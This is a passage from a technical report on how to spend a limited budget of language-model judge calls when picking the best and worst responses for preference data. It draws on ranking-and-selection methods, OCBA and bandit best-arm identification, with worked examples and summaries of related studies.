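1. Judge every candidate *n₀* times and calculate the variance *S_i²* of each one's scores.
2. Set the total for candidate *i* at *N_i* = (*hS_i*/δ)², rounded up, or at *n₀* if that is larger.
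3. Make the remaining judgments and pick the candidate with the highest overall average.

Rinott's *h* is larger than the constant for a known σ because *S_i* is only an estimate of σ. Nelson (2022), in *Let's Do Ranking & Selection*, runs the procedure with *n₀* = 50 on four designs for a system that sometimes fails. The resulting sample sizes are about 15% larger than a known σ would require, and a shorter first stage would increase that difference.

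The procedure uses the first stage only to estimate variances and ignores the averages. In Nelson's run, the design with the lowest average received 769 replications, while the winner received 625. A preference pipeline that worked this way would collect many judgments on responses whose first-stage averages already gave good reason to reject them.

### Dropping candidates along the way

Sequential elimination avoids this waste. Kim and Nelson's own procedure, called KN, works as follows:

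1. Judge every candidate *n₀* times. For each pair, calculate *S²*, the variance of the difference between their scores.
2. When every surviving candidate has *r* judgments, drop any whose average trails a surviving rival's by more than

$$W(r) = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{\delta}{2r}\left(\frac{h^2S^2}{\delta^2} - r\right)\right\}$$

3. If more than one candidate is left, judge each survivor once more and return to step 2.

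The tolerance *W* starts wide and shrinks to zero, so the procedure must end. Kim and Nelson compared this procedure, KN, with one that screens only once, after the first stage, and then applies Rinott's sample sizes to the survivors. With *n₀* = 10, both found the best of five inventory policies, but KN took 232 simulation runs while the two-stage procedure took 588.

The first stage can't be very short, though. KN's constant is

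$$h^2 = (n_0-1)\left[\left(\frac{2\alpha}{k-1}\right)^{-2/(n_0-1)} - 1\right]$$

where *k* is the number of candidates. For two candidates at 95% confidence with δ = σ, and first-stage variances that happen to be exactly right, KN may need up to 12 judgments of each if *n₀* = 10, up to 17 if *n₀* = 5, and up to 198 if *n₀* = 2. Estimating the noise separately for every prompt from two scores is therefore a bad idea.

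A developer can instead measure σ once, on a few hundred earlier prompts, treat it as known, and use an older elimination procedure by Edward Paulson (1964). For four candidates, with δ = σ and 95% confidence, one version drops a candidate after *r* judgments if its average trails the leader's by more than (8.2/*r* − 0.5)σ. Suppose the candidates have qualities of 8, 7.5, 7 and 5, with σ = 1. If their averages stay close to these values, the procedure drops the 5 after three judgments, the 7 after six and the 7.5 after nine. It uses 27 judgments in total, compared with 36 for Bechhofer's equal split. But the guarantee is weaker. Nelson notes that Paulson's original procedure has no proven guarantee of good selection, and the guarantee of correct selection doesn't cover this pool because the 8 leads by less than δ.

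Elimination also requires waiting for each round of scores before starting the next, and Kim and Nelson warn that this can cancel the benefit of parallel computing. The wait matters less for preference data, because a pipeline with thousands of prompts can judge one round for all of them in parallel, drop the losing responses and start the next round.

### Dividing a fixed number of judgments

A developer with a fixed budget wants to know which candidate response to judge next, whatever the resulting accuracy. Optimal computing budget allocation (OCBA) divides the judgments with the aim of maximizing the probability of correct selection. *Optimal Computing Budget Allocation via Sampling Based Unbiased Approximation* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2017) outlines where the rule comes from.

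Let *b* be the best candidate and δ_i the amount by which candidate *i* truly trails it. (Here δ_i is a fact about the pool, whereas δ was the user's choice.) With *N_i* normal judgments of each candidate, the chance that *i* ends up with a higher average than *b* is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{-\delta_i}{\sqrt{\sigma_b^2/N_b + \sigma_i^2/N_i}}\right)$$

where Φ is the normal distribution function. The chance that *b* beats all its rivals at once has no simple formula, so OCBA minimises the sum of these pairwise chances, which is never less than the chance of a wrong pick.

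Two conditions follow. First, assume that *b* has many more judgments than any rival, so that the noise in its average is negligible. Each pairwise chance then shrinks roughly as exp(−*N_i*δ_i²/2σ_i²). If one exponent lagged behind the others, that rival would account for nearly all the remaining error, so the best division keeps the exponents equal. Second, one more judgment of *b* should reduce the sum by as much as one more judgment of any rival. Together these give

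$$N_i \propto \left(\frac{\sigma_i}{\delta_i}\right)^2 \ \text{ for } i \neq b, \qquad N_b = \sigma_b\sqrt{\sum_{i\neq b}\frac{N_i^2}{\sigma_i^2}}$$

For the pool of 8, 7.5, 7 and 5 with σ = 1, the gaps are 0.5, 1 and 3. The rivals' shares are in the ratio 4 : 1 : 0.11, and the best candidate's share on the same scale is √(4² + 1² + 0.11²) = 4.12. With 100 judgments:

| Split | The 8 | The 7.5 | The 7 | The 5 | Chance of a wrong pick, at most |
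|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 3.9% |
| OCBA | 45 | 43 | 11 | 1 | 1.2% |

An even split would need about 160 judgments to match OCBA's accuracy. OCBA assumes that the best candidate gets far more judgments than any rival. That is false here, since the best candidate gets 45 and one rival gets 43, but the error does little harm. Without this assumption, the ideal shares for a very large budget are 46.6%, 46.1%, 6.6% and 0.7%.

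OCBA's advantage over an even split nearly disappears when there are fewer judgments. With 16 judgments, an even split of four per candidate has a pairwise error sum of 32%. The OCBA shares, rounded to 7, 6, 2 and 1, lower it only to 29%, even if the developer knows the candidates' true qualities in advance. Pipelines that judge four candidates once each have an even smaller budget, so they have little to gain from dividing it differently.

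### Estimating and allocating at the same time

The rule needs the true qualities and variances, which are what the judgments are meant to reveal. In practice a program estimates them as it goes:

1. Judge every candidate *n₀* times.
2. Calculate each average and variance, and treat the current leader as the best.
3. Put these estimates into the OCBA formulas to get each candidate's share of the judgments so far plus a small extra batch.
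4. Spend the batch on candidates that are below their shares.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out, then pick the leader.

A poor first estimate sends judgments to the wrong candidates. Suppose *n₀* = 2 and the best candidate in the example, the 8, averages 6.8 by chance, while the others average exactly their true values. The formulas then treat the 7.5 as the best and give it 42% of the judgments, while the 7 gets 37% and the 8 gets only 19%. This error tends to correct itself, since 19 judgments out of 100 are enough to pull the average of the 8 back up.

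An error in a candidate's estimated variance can be permanent. Shares of the judgments are proportional to σ_i², so a candidate whose first scores are identical has an estimated variance of zero and receives no more while it trails the leader. With whole-number scores and σ = 1, two scores agree about 27% of the time, so an excellent response that draws two identical low scores may never be judged again. As with elimination, the remedy is to pool the variance over many candidates or set a minimum for it.

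Jin and colleagues tested another improvement for small budgets. They estimated the actual probability of correct selection by simulating random outcomes for each possible division of the budget, instead of using the sum of pairwise chances, which can exceed 1 early on. On problems with five and ten alternatives, their method did better than sequential OCBA, and its advantage was larger with two initial measurements of each alternative than with five. Simulating outcomes takes very little compute compared with a language model call, so this little-known version deserves more attention for preference data.

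### Correct selection or small losses

OCBA spends most of its judgments on near-ties, which are often the least important comparisons. Take the five candidates from the start of the report, with true qualities of 9.0, 8.9, 6, 5 and 2, and σ = 1:

| Judgments | Chance of picking the 9.0 | Expected opportunity cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 in all: 2 of each | 54% | 0.05 |
| 100 in all: 20 of each | 62% | 0.04 |
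| 100 in all: 47 of each of the top two, 2 of each of the others | 69% | 0.03 |

The allocation in the last row is as close to the one OCBA recommends as a minimum of two judgments allows. The extra ninety judgments raise the probability of correct selection by fifteen percentage points but improve the expected quality of the chosen response by only 0.02 points.

Opportunity cost is the better target for most preference data because it gives most weight to mistakes that could do real damage, such as training on a much worse response. *An Optimal Opportunity Cost Selection Procedure for a Fixed Number of Designs* (Gao and Shi, 2014) derives a rule that multiplies the chance of each pairwise error by the size of the gap and minimises the total. The rule was tested on ten alternatives with exponential outputs and on ten with success-or-failure outputs, which resemble the verdicts of a judge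 that only passes or fails a response. Both tests started with 20 measurements of each alternative. The rule gave the lowest expected opportunity cost, an even split gave the highest, and two rules designed for normally distributed noise fell in between.

For very large budgets, however, both targets lead to the same division. The gaps multiply the error chances by fixed amounts, while the chances themselves shrink exponentially as the budget grows, so the near-ties eventually dominate either sum. Opportunity cost is still useful in practice because it shows when to stop judging.

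A developer can use a value-of-information rule to decide when to stop judging. Chau and colleagues describe a version that calculates how much one more measurement of an alternative would improve the expected quality of the final pick. For two candidates tied after two judgments each, with σ = 1 and no prior opinion about their quality, a third judgment of one candidate improves it by about 0.16 points. If they are still tied after ten judgments each, one more judgment improves it by about 0.04. The developer can stop when this gain is worth less than what the same compute would achieve elsewhere.

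### Keeping both ends of the ranking

Some users want several good alternatives instead of one. The usual extension of OCBA for this case, published by Chun-Hung Chen and colleagues in 2008, places a cut-off between the *m*-th best alternative and the next. Each alternative's share of the judgments is proportional to (σ_i/*d_i*)², where *d_i* is its distance from the cut-off, so alternatives far from the cut-off in either direction get fewer judgments. This would suit a pipeline that keeps, say, the best four of sixteen responses for later comparison.

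A pipeline that pairs the highest scorer with the lowest also has to find the worst candidate, but the standard OCBA division gives the 5 only one judgment in the four-candidate example. If that one score were high by chance, the 5 could rank above the 7, and the pipeline would then reject the wrong response. The pairwise chances of error about the best and worst candidates add up to 4.7%. Moving two judgments from the top pair to the 5, for a split of 44, 42, 11 and 3, reduces the total to 1.3%.

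The same reasoning gives a rough general rule. Each candidate in the middle should get a share based on its gap to the nearer end, and each end should get at least the share implied by its gap to its closest rival. In the example, this rule comes within one judgment of the better split. It follows from the error bound, but nobody appears to have tested it on preference pairs.

Near-ties matter little at the bottom of the pool, just as at the top. If two candidates are nearly equally bad, either can serve as the rejected response, so the pipeline doesn't need to determine which is worse.

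### The closest uses with language models

No published study appears to have used an indifference-zone procedure or OCBA to choose the two responses in a preference pair. The most similar experiments apply ranking and selection to other things that a language model scores.

Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *Budgeted Prompt-Set Expansion and Refinement for Language Models via Simulation Optimization*, used OCBA to choose among prompts. In one task, they compared prompts instructing Claude 3.5 Sonnet to find fraudulent credit-card transactions. For each evaluation, they ran a prompt on ten transactions and calculated an F1 score, which combines the share of frauds found with the share of flagged transactions that were fraudulent. The rival method fitted a statistical model to predict a prompt's score from the scores of similar prompts.

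| Prompts in the pool | Evaluations | F1 of OCBA's pick | F1 of the predictive model's pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| 20 | 250 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 250 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| 200 | 250 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| 500 | 250 | 0.70 | 0.82 |

OCBA did slightly better than the predictive model with 20 prompts, although the difference is smaller than the variation between runs. With 100 prompts or more, the predictive model was clearly ahead, because OCBA doesn't use one prompt's score to estimate another's. OCBA beat two value-of-information methods in every setting, but the comparison didn't include an even split of judgments, so it doesn't show how much OCBA's allocation contributed. The results for small pools are the relevant ones for preference data, because four or five responses offer little scope for predicting one score from another.

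In *Efficient Budget Allocation for Large-Scale LLM-Enabled Virtual Screening*, Li, Fan and Hong (2024) study a case closer to repeated judging. They asked Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, how much a customer would pay for various laptops. They aimed to find ten designs, each worth no more than $30 less than the true tenth best. They first collected 4,000 answers about each design and treated the average as its true value, then tested their procedure on answers drawn from that collection.

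The procedure queries every design a few times to rank them roughly, queries the promising designs more, and then uses the remaining queries on whichever designs currently lead. With an average budget of 400 queries per design, it met the aim in 97.6% of 500 trials with 36 designs, and in every trial with 360, 1,080 and 3,240 designs. When Li and colleagues instead gave the model the whole list and asked it to name the top ten, the model never succeeded. In separate tests on artificial data, the procedure also outperformed the subset version of OCBA on large pools.

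This shows that sequential allocation can reliably recover a language model's average judgments, but not that those judgments are correct, because the model's average served as the ground truth. The 400 queries per design are also far more than preference pipelines use.

Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, used scored responses of the kind found in preference data, from the HelpSteer2 and Summarize-From-Feedback datasets. A judge's scores vary much more for some responses than for others, so their method gives each new judgment to the response with the largest σ_i²/*n_i*, the variance of its scores divided by the number of judgments it has received. Each response's share of the judgments ends up proportional to its variance. The method needed almost half as many judgments as the closest practical alternatives to reach the same worst-case error in the estimated scores.

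The aim there was to measure every response accurately rather than to choose between them. Their rule ignores how far each candidate trails the leader. When all the variances are equal, as in the four-candidate example, it gives every candidate 25 judgments, so the error stays at the 3.9% of an even split. The rule is suitable when the scores themselves will be published or used to train a reward model. *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (2026) extends the problem to several judges with different costs and reliability, again with accurate scores as the goal.

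### Whole-number scores and shared errors

The formulas assume that judgments are independent and normally distributed, but most prompted judges give whole numbers. Kim and Nelson say that non-normal data are usually harmless in simulation because each output is typically an average over many events, such as a day's customers. That reason doesn't apply to a single judge score, which isn't an average.

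The sample-size formula still works fairly well. Suppose a judge scores two responses either 7 or 8, giving the first an 8 with probability 0.8 and the second an 8 with probability 0.3. The normal formula, with both variances known, requires four judgments of each response for 95% confidence. The exact probability of choosing the better response is 93% if ties are broken at random. Rounding is a more serious problem when the judge is very consistent. If it would always place two responses at about 7.1 and 7.4 but can report only whole numbers, both get a 7 every time, and repeating the judgments cannot separate them. A judge with more random variation would sometimes give the second response an 8, and averaging would reveal the difference.

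A procedure's confidence statements are more easily wrong than its picks. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) tested adaptive judging on 100 HelpSteer2 responses, using two judges that score helpfulness from 1 to 5. The goal was to count the responses to which a judge gives a 5 more than three-quarters of the time. With a statistical model that estimated a separate probability for each score, adaptive judging matched the final accuracy of an even split with 81–88% fewer judgments, and the 90% intervals contained the right count in 98–100% of runs. A second model assumed that the scores came from an underlying normal variable. Under adaptive judging, its intervals contained the right count in only 13–23% of runs, because the extra judgments went to the uncertain responses that the model described badly.

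That experiment took the chance of each score from the probabilities the judge assigned to the five possible score tokens, which gave the long-run average without repeated sampling. Developers can avoid repeated judging in the same way with any judge that gives its score immediately and exposes these probabilities. Allocating judgments therefore matters mainly for judges that write out their reasoning first, since the reasoning changes from run to run.

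Independence is easy to arrange by making each judgment in a separate call with no shared conversation history, as Li and colleagues did. Scores are not independent if one call scores several candidates together, because the judge may mark one down for looking weak beside another. Some dependence is useful, however. Simulation researchers deliberately expose all alternatives to the same random events, so that the effects of those events cancel when they compare the results. In one of Nelson's examples, this reduced the number of systems still in contention after ten runs from 16 to 3. Similarly, instead of writing new criteria for every call, a judge could write them once per round and apply them to all the candidates, so that harsh criteria lower every score by a similar amount.

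OCBA also assumes that all scores of a candidate come from the same distribution, so a pipeline shouldn't combine scores from before and after a change of judge model. Wang and Zhou (2023), in *Data-Driven Optimal Computing Budget Allocation Under Input Uncertainty*, study the systematic error that arises when a simulation's assumptions, such as those about customer demand, are wrong. Correcting these assumptions takes new real-world data, which for a language-model judge would be results from an exact checker or human ratings.

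## Which bandit algorithms find the best response with few judgments?

OCBA needs estimates of every candidate's quality and noise, and a pipeline that judges each response only a few times has poor estimates of both. Bandit theory offers simpler rules that need only the scores, and proofs of the minimum number of judgments any rule needs. Like OCBA, these rules don't correct for a judge's bias.

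### Fixed budget, fixed confidence and the hardness of a pool

*Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence* (Garivier and Kaufmann, 2016) describes two versions of the problem, which correspond to the two approaches in ranking and selection. With a fixed budget, as in OCBA, the developer sets the number of judgments and tries to minimize the chance of a wrong pick. With fixed confidence, as in indifference-zone procedures, the developer sets the acceptable chance of a wrong pick, say 5%, and tries to minimize the average number of judgments needed to reach it. Most preference pipelines have a fixed budget.

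Both versions are harder when rivals are close to the best candidate. Write Δ_i for the amount by which candidate *i* truly trails the best, in units of the judge's random error σ. Telling two candidates apart takes a number of judgments proportional to 1/Δ². Audibert, Bubeck and Munos, in *Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits*, prove that finding the best of *K* candidates takes a number proportional to the sum of these terms, up to a factor that grows with the logarithm of *K*:

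$$H = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{1}{\Delta_i^2}$$

The best candidate has no gap of its own, so it counts with the gap of its closest rival.

Under an even split, the number of judgments needed is instead proportional to *K*/Δ_min², where Δ_min is the smallest gap, because every candidate gets as many judgments as the closest rival needs. Comparing this with *H* shows how much an uneven split could save. In a pool of sixteen with σ = 1, where one candidate is worth 8, one 7.5 and the other fourteen 6, *H* is 4 + 4 + 14 × 0.25 = 11.5 and *K*/Δ_min² is 64, so uneven judging should help a lot. If the best candidate is worth 8 and the other fifteen 7, both quantities are 16, so it should help very little.

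### Sequential halving

Karnin, Koren and Somekh (2013), in *Almost Optimal Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits*, introduced a rule called sequential halving. It divides the budget equally among log₂ *K* rounds. In each round, it judges all surviving candidates equally often and then drops the half with the lowest averages. With 16 candidates and 192 judgments, there are four rounds of 48:

| Round | Candidates left | Judgments of each | Running total for each |
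|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | 9 |
| 3 | 4 | 12 | 21 |
| 4 | 2 | 24 | 45 |

An even split gives every candidate 12 judgments. In the first pool, nearly all the risk comes from confusing the 8 with the 7.5. With 12 judgments each, the 7.5 comes out ahead 11% of the time. With the 45 each that sequential halving gives its two finalists, this happens about 1% of the time. Sequential halving is very unlikely to drop the 8 earlier, because at least eight rivals would have to beat it in the first round. An even split would need 720 judgments in total to be as accurate.

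In the second pool, sequential halving picks the wrong candidate about 6% of the time, and an even split about 7%. Most of sequential halving's errors happen in the first round, where three judgments per candidate are sometimes too few to keep the 8 in the top half.

These figures assume that the program keeps the scores from earlier rounds, which takes no extra compute. If each round uses only its own scores, the final comparison in the first pool uses 24 judgments of each finalist, and the error rises to about 4%.

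Sequential halving has no settings to tune and doesn't need to know σ or the gaps. Karnin and colleagues prove that the number of judgments it needs is within a doubly logarithmic factor of the theoretical minimum, and this factor grows extremely slowly. It also has few rounds, which suits judging many prompts in parallel. If the judge's scores vary more for some responses than for others, a version in *Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification with Heterogeneous Reward Variances* (2023) accounts for this when dividing the judgments within each round.

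In *Revisiting Simple Regret*, Zhao, Stephens and colleagues (2023) studied how often sequential halving returns a candidate nearly as good as the best, which matters more for training data than finding the exact winner. They prove that this is easier when the pool contains several good candidates, since any of them will do. When quality is spread across the pool in a certain smooth way, the number of judgments needed to get within a given distance of the best doesn't grow with pool size, apart from logarithmic factors. Indifference-zone procedures require the user to choose such a distance, δ, in advance, but sequential halving doesn't. For budgets too small to judge every candidate once, they also give a version that runs sequential halving on random subsets of the pool.

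A preference pair also needs a rejected response. The pipeline can use the lowest scorer from the first round, which has only three judgments. Three are enough in the first pool, where fourteen candidates are equally bad. If one candidate is much worse than the rest and the developer wants the widest gap, it is worth judging the lowest scorers a few more times.

### Confidence bounds

Another family of algorithms chooses one judgment at a time. UCB-E, which Audibert and colleagues introduced, gives each candidate an optimistic score,

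$$B_i = \bar{X}_i + \sqrt{\frac{a}{N_i}}$$

where *X̄_i* is its average so far, *N_i* its number of judgments and *a* a constant. The next judgment always goes to the candidate with the highest *B_i*. Suppose *a* = 4, one response has averaged 7.5 over ten judgments and another has averaged 7.0 over two. Their optimistic scores are 8.1 and 8.4, so the algorithm judges the second response again. A poor response soon has an optimistic score below the leader's and gets no more judgments.

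Choosing *a* is difficult because the best value depends on *H*, which nobody knows before judging the pool. If *a* is too small, a good response with unlucky early scores may never get another judgment. If it is too large, UCB-E splits the judgments evenly among the candidates. Audibert and colleagues therefore proposed a second rule, successive rejects, which has no parameter to tune. It drops one candidate at the end of each phase, whereas sequential halving drops half of the remaining candidates.

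The published guarantees for these rules are of little use at the budgets of preference pipelines. For scores between 0 and 1, Audibert and colleagues prove that the chance of a wrong pick under UCB-E is at most 2*nK* exp(−(*n* − *K*)/18*H*), where *n* is the number of judgments. With 16 candidates and 192 judgments, this bound is above 1 for every possible pool, and so is their bound for successive rejects. The proofs show how the error shrinks as the budget grows, but a developer has to run simulations to find the error at a particular budget.

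Zhou, Belardi and colleagues (2024), in *On Speeding Up Language Model Evaluation*, tested UCB-E and a variant on finding the best language model or prompt for a benchmark. The algorithms needed 5–15% of the usual evaluations, whereas an even split needed at least 90% on some datasets. The savings depended on the gaps. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark where GPT-4 Turbo grades responses to instructions, *H* was 966 for 154 models but 4,462 without GPT-4 Turbo, because the remaining leaders were closer together. When the gaps were small, the variant did better by predicting a model's results on some questions from its results on others. These numbers don't carry over to preference pairs, where a pool has perhaps four or sixteen responses and each response gets a few judgments instead of hundreds.

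*Simple Bayesian Algorithms for Best-Arm Identification* (Russo, 2016) proposes a simpler way to choose the next judgment. The program uses the scores so far to calculate each candidate's probability of being the best, then flips a coin to decide which of the two most probable candidates to judge. Russo proves that, for any pool of candidates, as the number of judgments grows, evidence for the true best builds up at least half as fast as under the best possible allocation. A variant ranks candidates by how much better than the others each is expected to be, which suits a developer who cares how far the chosen response falls short of the best.

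### The fewest judgments any method can use

Garivier and Kaufmann prove a lower bound for the fixed-confidence problem. A method that promises 95% accuracy on every pool has to rule out every alternative in which a different candidate is the best. The alternatives that are hardest to rule out are those in which the leader is slightly worse than it looks and one rival is slightly better, so that they swap places. If α is the accepted chance of a wrong pick, the average number of judgments must be at least

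$$T^* \left[\alpha\ln\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} + (1-\alpha)\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\right]$$

where *T*\* depends on the pool. For normally distributed scores, it lies between 2*H* and 4*H*. The bracket is 2.65 for 95% accuracy and 4.50 for 99%.

In the pool of 8, 7.5, 7 and 5 from the discussion of OCBA, *H* is 9.1 and *T*\* is 34.5. A method with a 95% guarantee on every pool therefore needs at least 91 judgments on average here, and one with a 99% guarantee needs at least 155. If the method judges all four candidates equally often, the minimum at 95% rises to 170. These numbers are large for one prompt, almost entirely because the top two candidates are only half a point apart. An indifference-zone procedure can stop sooner because it doesn't guarantee finding the best candidate when another is close to it.

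The bound also gives the ideal shares of judgments, which nearly match OCBA's. Let *x_i* be the number of judgments of rival *i* divided by the number for the best candidate. When all candidates have the same σ, both methods require the squares of the *x_i* to add up to 1. The only difference is that OCBA makes *x_i* proportional to 1/Δ_i², while Garivier and Kaufmann's condition makes *x_i*/(1 + *x_i*) proportional to 1/Δ_i². With many close rivals, each *x_i* is small, so the two rules nearly agree. With one close rival, *x_i* is near 1 and the rules differ slightly, which is why OCBA's shares for this pool were a little different from the ideal ones. Garivier and Kaufmann's algorithm, Track-and-Stop, recalculates the ideal shares after every judgment and makes sure no candidate goes unjudged for too long.

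The fixed-budget version is less well understood. *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier, 2014) shows that it can be easier than the fixed-confidence version when there are two candidates. For larger pools, Carpentier and Locatelli proved that the chance of a wrong pick can't always shrink faster than about exp(−*n*/(*H* log *K*)), where log *K* is 2.8 for sixteen candidates. *An Algorithm for Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification with Combinatorial Exploration* (2025) describes this result as a key difference between the two versions. *Fixed Budget is No Harder Than Fixed Confidence in Best-Arm Identification* (2026) shows that any extra difficulty of a fixed budget is limited to logarithmic factors of this kind.

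### Comparing two responses at a time

All these algorithms use scores. A judge can also read two responses and pick the better one, which bandit theory calls a dueling bandit problem. Comparisons help mainly because a judge with coarse scores may rate two responses equally every time. Shown both together, the same judge might prefer the better one 70% of the time, and then a majority vote over fifteen comparisons is right 95% of the time. Wu, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer*, add that scores are prone to calibration problems, such as a judge marking more harshly in one call than in another. In a comparison, the judge applies the same standard to both responses.

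The drawback of pairwise comparison is that it takes many judgments. Scoring a response once helps to compare it with every other response in the pool, while comparing two responses gives direct evidence only about that pair. Sixteen candidates form 120 pairs, so 192 comparisons average only 1.6 per pair. Each comparison also requires the judge to read two responses.

A knockout tournament among sixteen responses needs only fifteen matches, but the best response has to win four in a row. If it beats any rival in 70% of comparisons, it wins the tournament 24% of the time with one comparison per match. Using eleven comparisons per match, 165 in total, raises that to 72%.

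Wu and colleagues used an algorithm called Double Thompson Sampling to concentrate on informative pairs:

1. For each candidate, count the rivals that it might still beat more than half the time, given the results so far. Keep the candidates with the highest count.
2. For every pair, draw a plausible win rate at random from the range that the results allow. Pick the candidate that wins the most pairs under these draws.
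3. Among the rivals that it has not clearly beaten, draw new win rates and pick the one that looks hardest to beat.
4. Have the judge compare the two, and record the winner.

The algorithm was used to choose prompts rather than responses. On four question-answering tasks, starting from fifty prompts, it found better prompts in fewer comparisons than random pairing or an older dueling bandit algorithm did.

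Their tests also show that a poor judge limits the method. On a task about geometric shapes with twenty prompts, the algorithm found the best prompt by the fourth round when it used a simulated perfect judge. With Llama 3.3 70B as the judge, its choice stayed between sixth and eighth place however long it ran, because the judge's verdicts were only slightly better than chance when the two prompts being compared gave different answers. Replacing the judge with Claude Sonnet 4.5 largely solved the problem.

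Comparisons can also be cyclic. A judge might prefer A to B for accuracy, B to C for clarity and C to A for completeness. Average scores can't form a cycle, because numbers have an order. When comparisons form a cycle, there may be no Condorcet winner, which is a candidate that beats every other more than half the time. The usual substitute is the Copeland winner, the candidate that beats the most rivals. In a three-way cycle, each candidate beats one rival, so all three tie, and more comparisons won't break the tie. In a knockout among A, B and C, the winner depends on which two meet first.

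A cycle among the top responses A, B and C does little harm to preference data if the pool also contains a response D that loses to all three. The pipeline can pair any of them with D, and the judge would agree with the label. Pairing two members of the cycle would be a mistake, because the judge's comparisons with the third response suggest the opposite label.

### Finding the best response or estimating every score

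The method of Saha and colleagues, which divides judgments by variance, is designed to estimate every score accurately, including those of bad responses. If the variances are known and *B* is the total number of judgments, then with probability at least 1 − α, every one of *K* estimated scores is within

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{B}\,\ln\frac{2K}{\alpha}}$$

of its long-run average. When the program has to estimate the variances first, the error shrinks at the same rate apart from logarithmic factors, with a larger constant. For an even split, the same argument replaces the sum of the variances with *K* times the largest variance. The possible saving therefore depends on how unequal the variances are: if the average variance is half the largest, the method needs half as many judgments for the same bound.

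Saha and colleagues tested their method on 1,000 responses from HelpSteer2, with Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 nano as judges. They collected 30 scores per response on each of four criteria and simulated further judging by drawing from these. For helpfulness scores from GPT-4.1 nano, the largest error in any response's estimated score was 0.41 with an even split of 50,000 judgments and 0.27 with their method. With 100,000 judgments, the even split's error was still 0.29. Across all eight combinations of judge and criterion, their method's error at 50,000 judgments was 16–36% lower than the even split's. In four of the eight, it was also lower than the even split's error at 100,000 judgments.

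The method first divided 20,164 judgments evenly among the responses, about twenty each, to estimate the variances. A pipeline that judges each response three or four times would not complete this stage. With a shorter first stage, the method's advantage at 50,000 judgments almost disappeared.

Estimating every score and finding the best response can require opposite allocations. Take the pool of 8, 7.5, 7 and 5 again, but suppose the judge is erratic about the last response, with a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1. It might be a confident answer with a serious error that the judge only sometimes notices. The table divides 120 judgments in three ways, using the OCBA shares in the form given by *Convergence Rate Analysis for Optimal Computing Budget Allocation Algorithms* (2022):

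| Split | The 8 | The 7.5 | The 7 | The 5 | Largest standard error of a score | Chance of a wrong pick, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0.55 | 2.6% |
| By variance | 10 | 10 | 10 | 90 | 0.32 | 14% |
| OCBA | 49 | 47 | 12 | 12 | 0.87 | 0.8% |

The variance rule gives three-quarters of the budget to the worst response and is much worse than an even split at choosing the best one. OCBA leaves the 5 with a very imprecise score, which is harmless because even a large error is unlikely to lift it above the 8. A pipeline that needs only the chosen response should avoid allocating by variance alone. If it must also reliably identify the 5 as the worst, the 5 needs more judgments than OCBA gives it, though far fewer than 90.

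### Several judges with different prices

*Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* adds a choice of judges. If judge *j* uses *c_j* units of compute per judgment and its scores for response *k* have variance σ²_kj, the best policy uses only the judge with the smallest *c_j*σ²_kj for each response. The same product of compute and error variance compares two judges under even judging, but here the best judge can differ between responses. Suppose judge A uses 1 unit of compute per judgment and judge B uses 10. On a mathematical answer, their variances might be 4 and 0.2, giving products of 4 and 2, so judge B is better. On a casual chat reply, the variances might be 1 and 0.5, giving products of 1 and 5, so judge A is better.

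The best way to divide the budget among responses depends on which errors matter. To minimise the largest error in any score, each response's budget should be proportional to *c*σ². To minimise the sum of the squared errors, it should be proportional to the square root of *c*σ², which gives responses with erratic scores a smaller share than the first rule does.

Since nobody knows the variances in advance, the algorithm first has every judge score every response several times. It then adds a safety margin to each estimated standard deviation, so that a response with a few identical scores still gets more judgments. The first stage uses a lot of compute, because even with two scores from each of three judges, every response gets six judgments before the algorithm chooses a judge for it. For preference data, it would be more practical to measure each judge's variance once per prompt type and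 assign judges by type.

On HelpSteer2 scores from three judges, the algorithm was more accurate than an even split. All three judges had the same cost in that test, so only the experiments on artificial data examined differences in cost. The theory assumes that all judges would give a response the same average score in the long run. On HelpSteer2, the error stopped falling before it reached zero, possibly because the judges' averages differed from the consensus scores used as ground truth.

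### Cascades: a cheap judge first, a stronger one if needed

Judges that use different amounts of compute can also work in sequence. A reward model with λ = 0.06 can score sixteen candidates with about one unit of compute, where a unit is the compute needed to generate one candidate. If a reasoning judge with λ = 4 then scores only the top four, judging takes about 17 units in total, compared with 64 if the reasoning judge scores all sixteen. However, the reward model may leave the best response out of the top four.

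Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, give a method for deciding how long the shortlist must be. It needs a calibration set of prompts for which people have already picked the best candidate:

1. On each calibration prompt, find where the judge ranks the response that people preferred.
2. Choose a length *k* so that this response is in the judge's top *k* on a share 1 − α of the prompts. With 999 prompts and α = 0.1, *k* is the 900th smallest rank.
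3. For a new prompt, keep the top *k* candidates. Accept the judge's favourite only if its lead over the others on the shortlist exceeds a threshold, and otherwise make no decision.
4. Set the threshold on the calibration set so that, when the preferred response is on the shortlist, an accepted pick is wrong with probability at most ε.

Accepted picks then agree with people at least (1 − ε)(1 − α) of the time, or 81% when ε and α are both 0.1. The guarantee can fail if the calibration sample is unlucky, but in these experiments it should hold in at least 90% of cases. It assumes that new prompts resemble the calibration prompts, and that the shortlist misses the preferred response less often when the judge is more confident.

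In the experiments, one judge made both the shortlist and the final choice. But the proof for the shortlist holds for any scoring rule, so a reward model that takes little compute could make the shortlist instead, although the list might need to be longer.

The two steps matter because a judge's confidence becomes unreliable with many candidates. The probability is split among all of them, so a low probability for the favourite may mean either that the choice is doubtful or that the pool is large. On a summarization dataset, Li and colleagues found that a one-step method with a single confidence threshold met its target in 82% of random data splits with 5 candidates, but only 50% with 20. The two-step method stayed above 90%.

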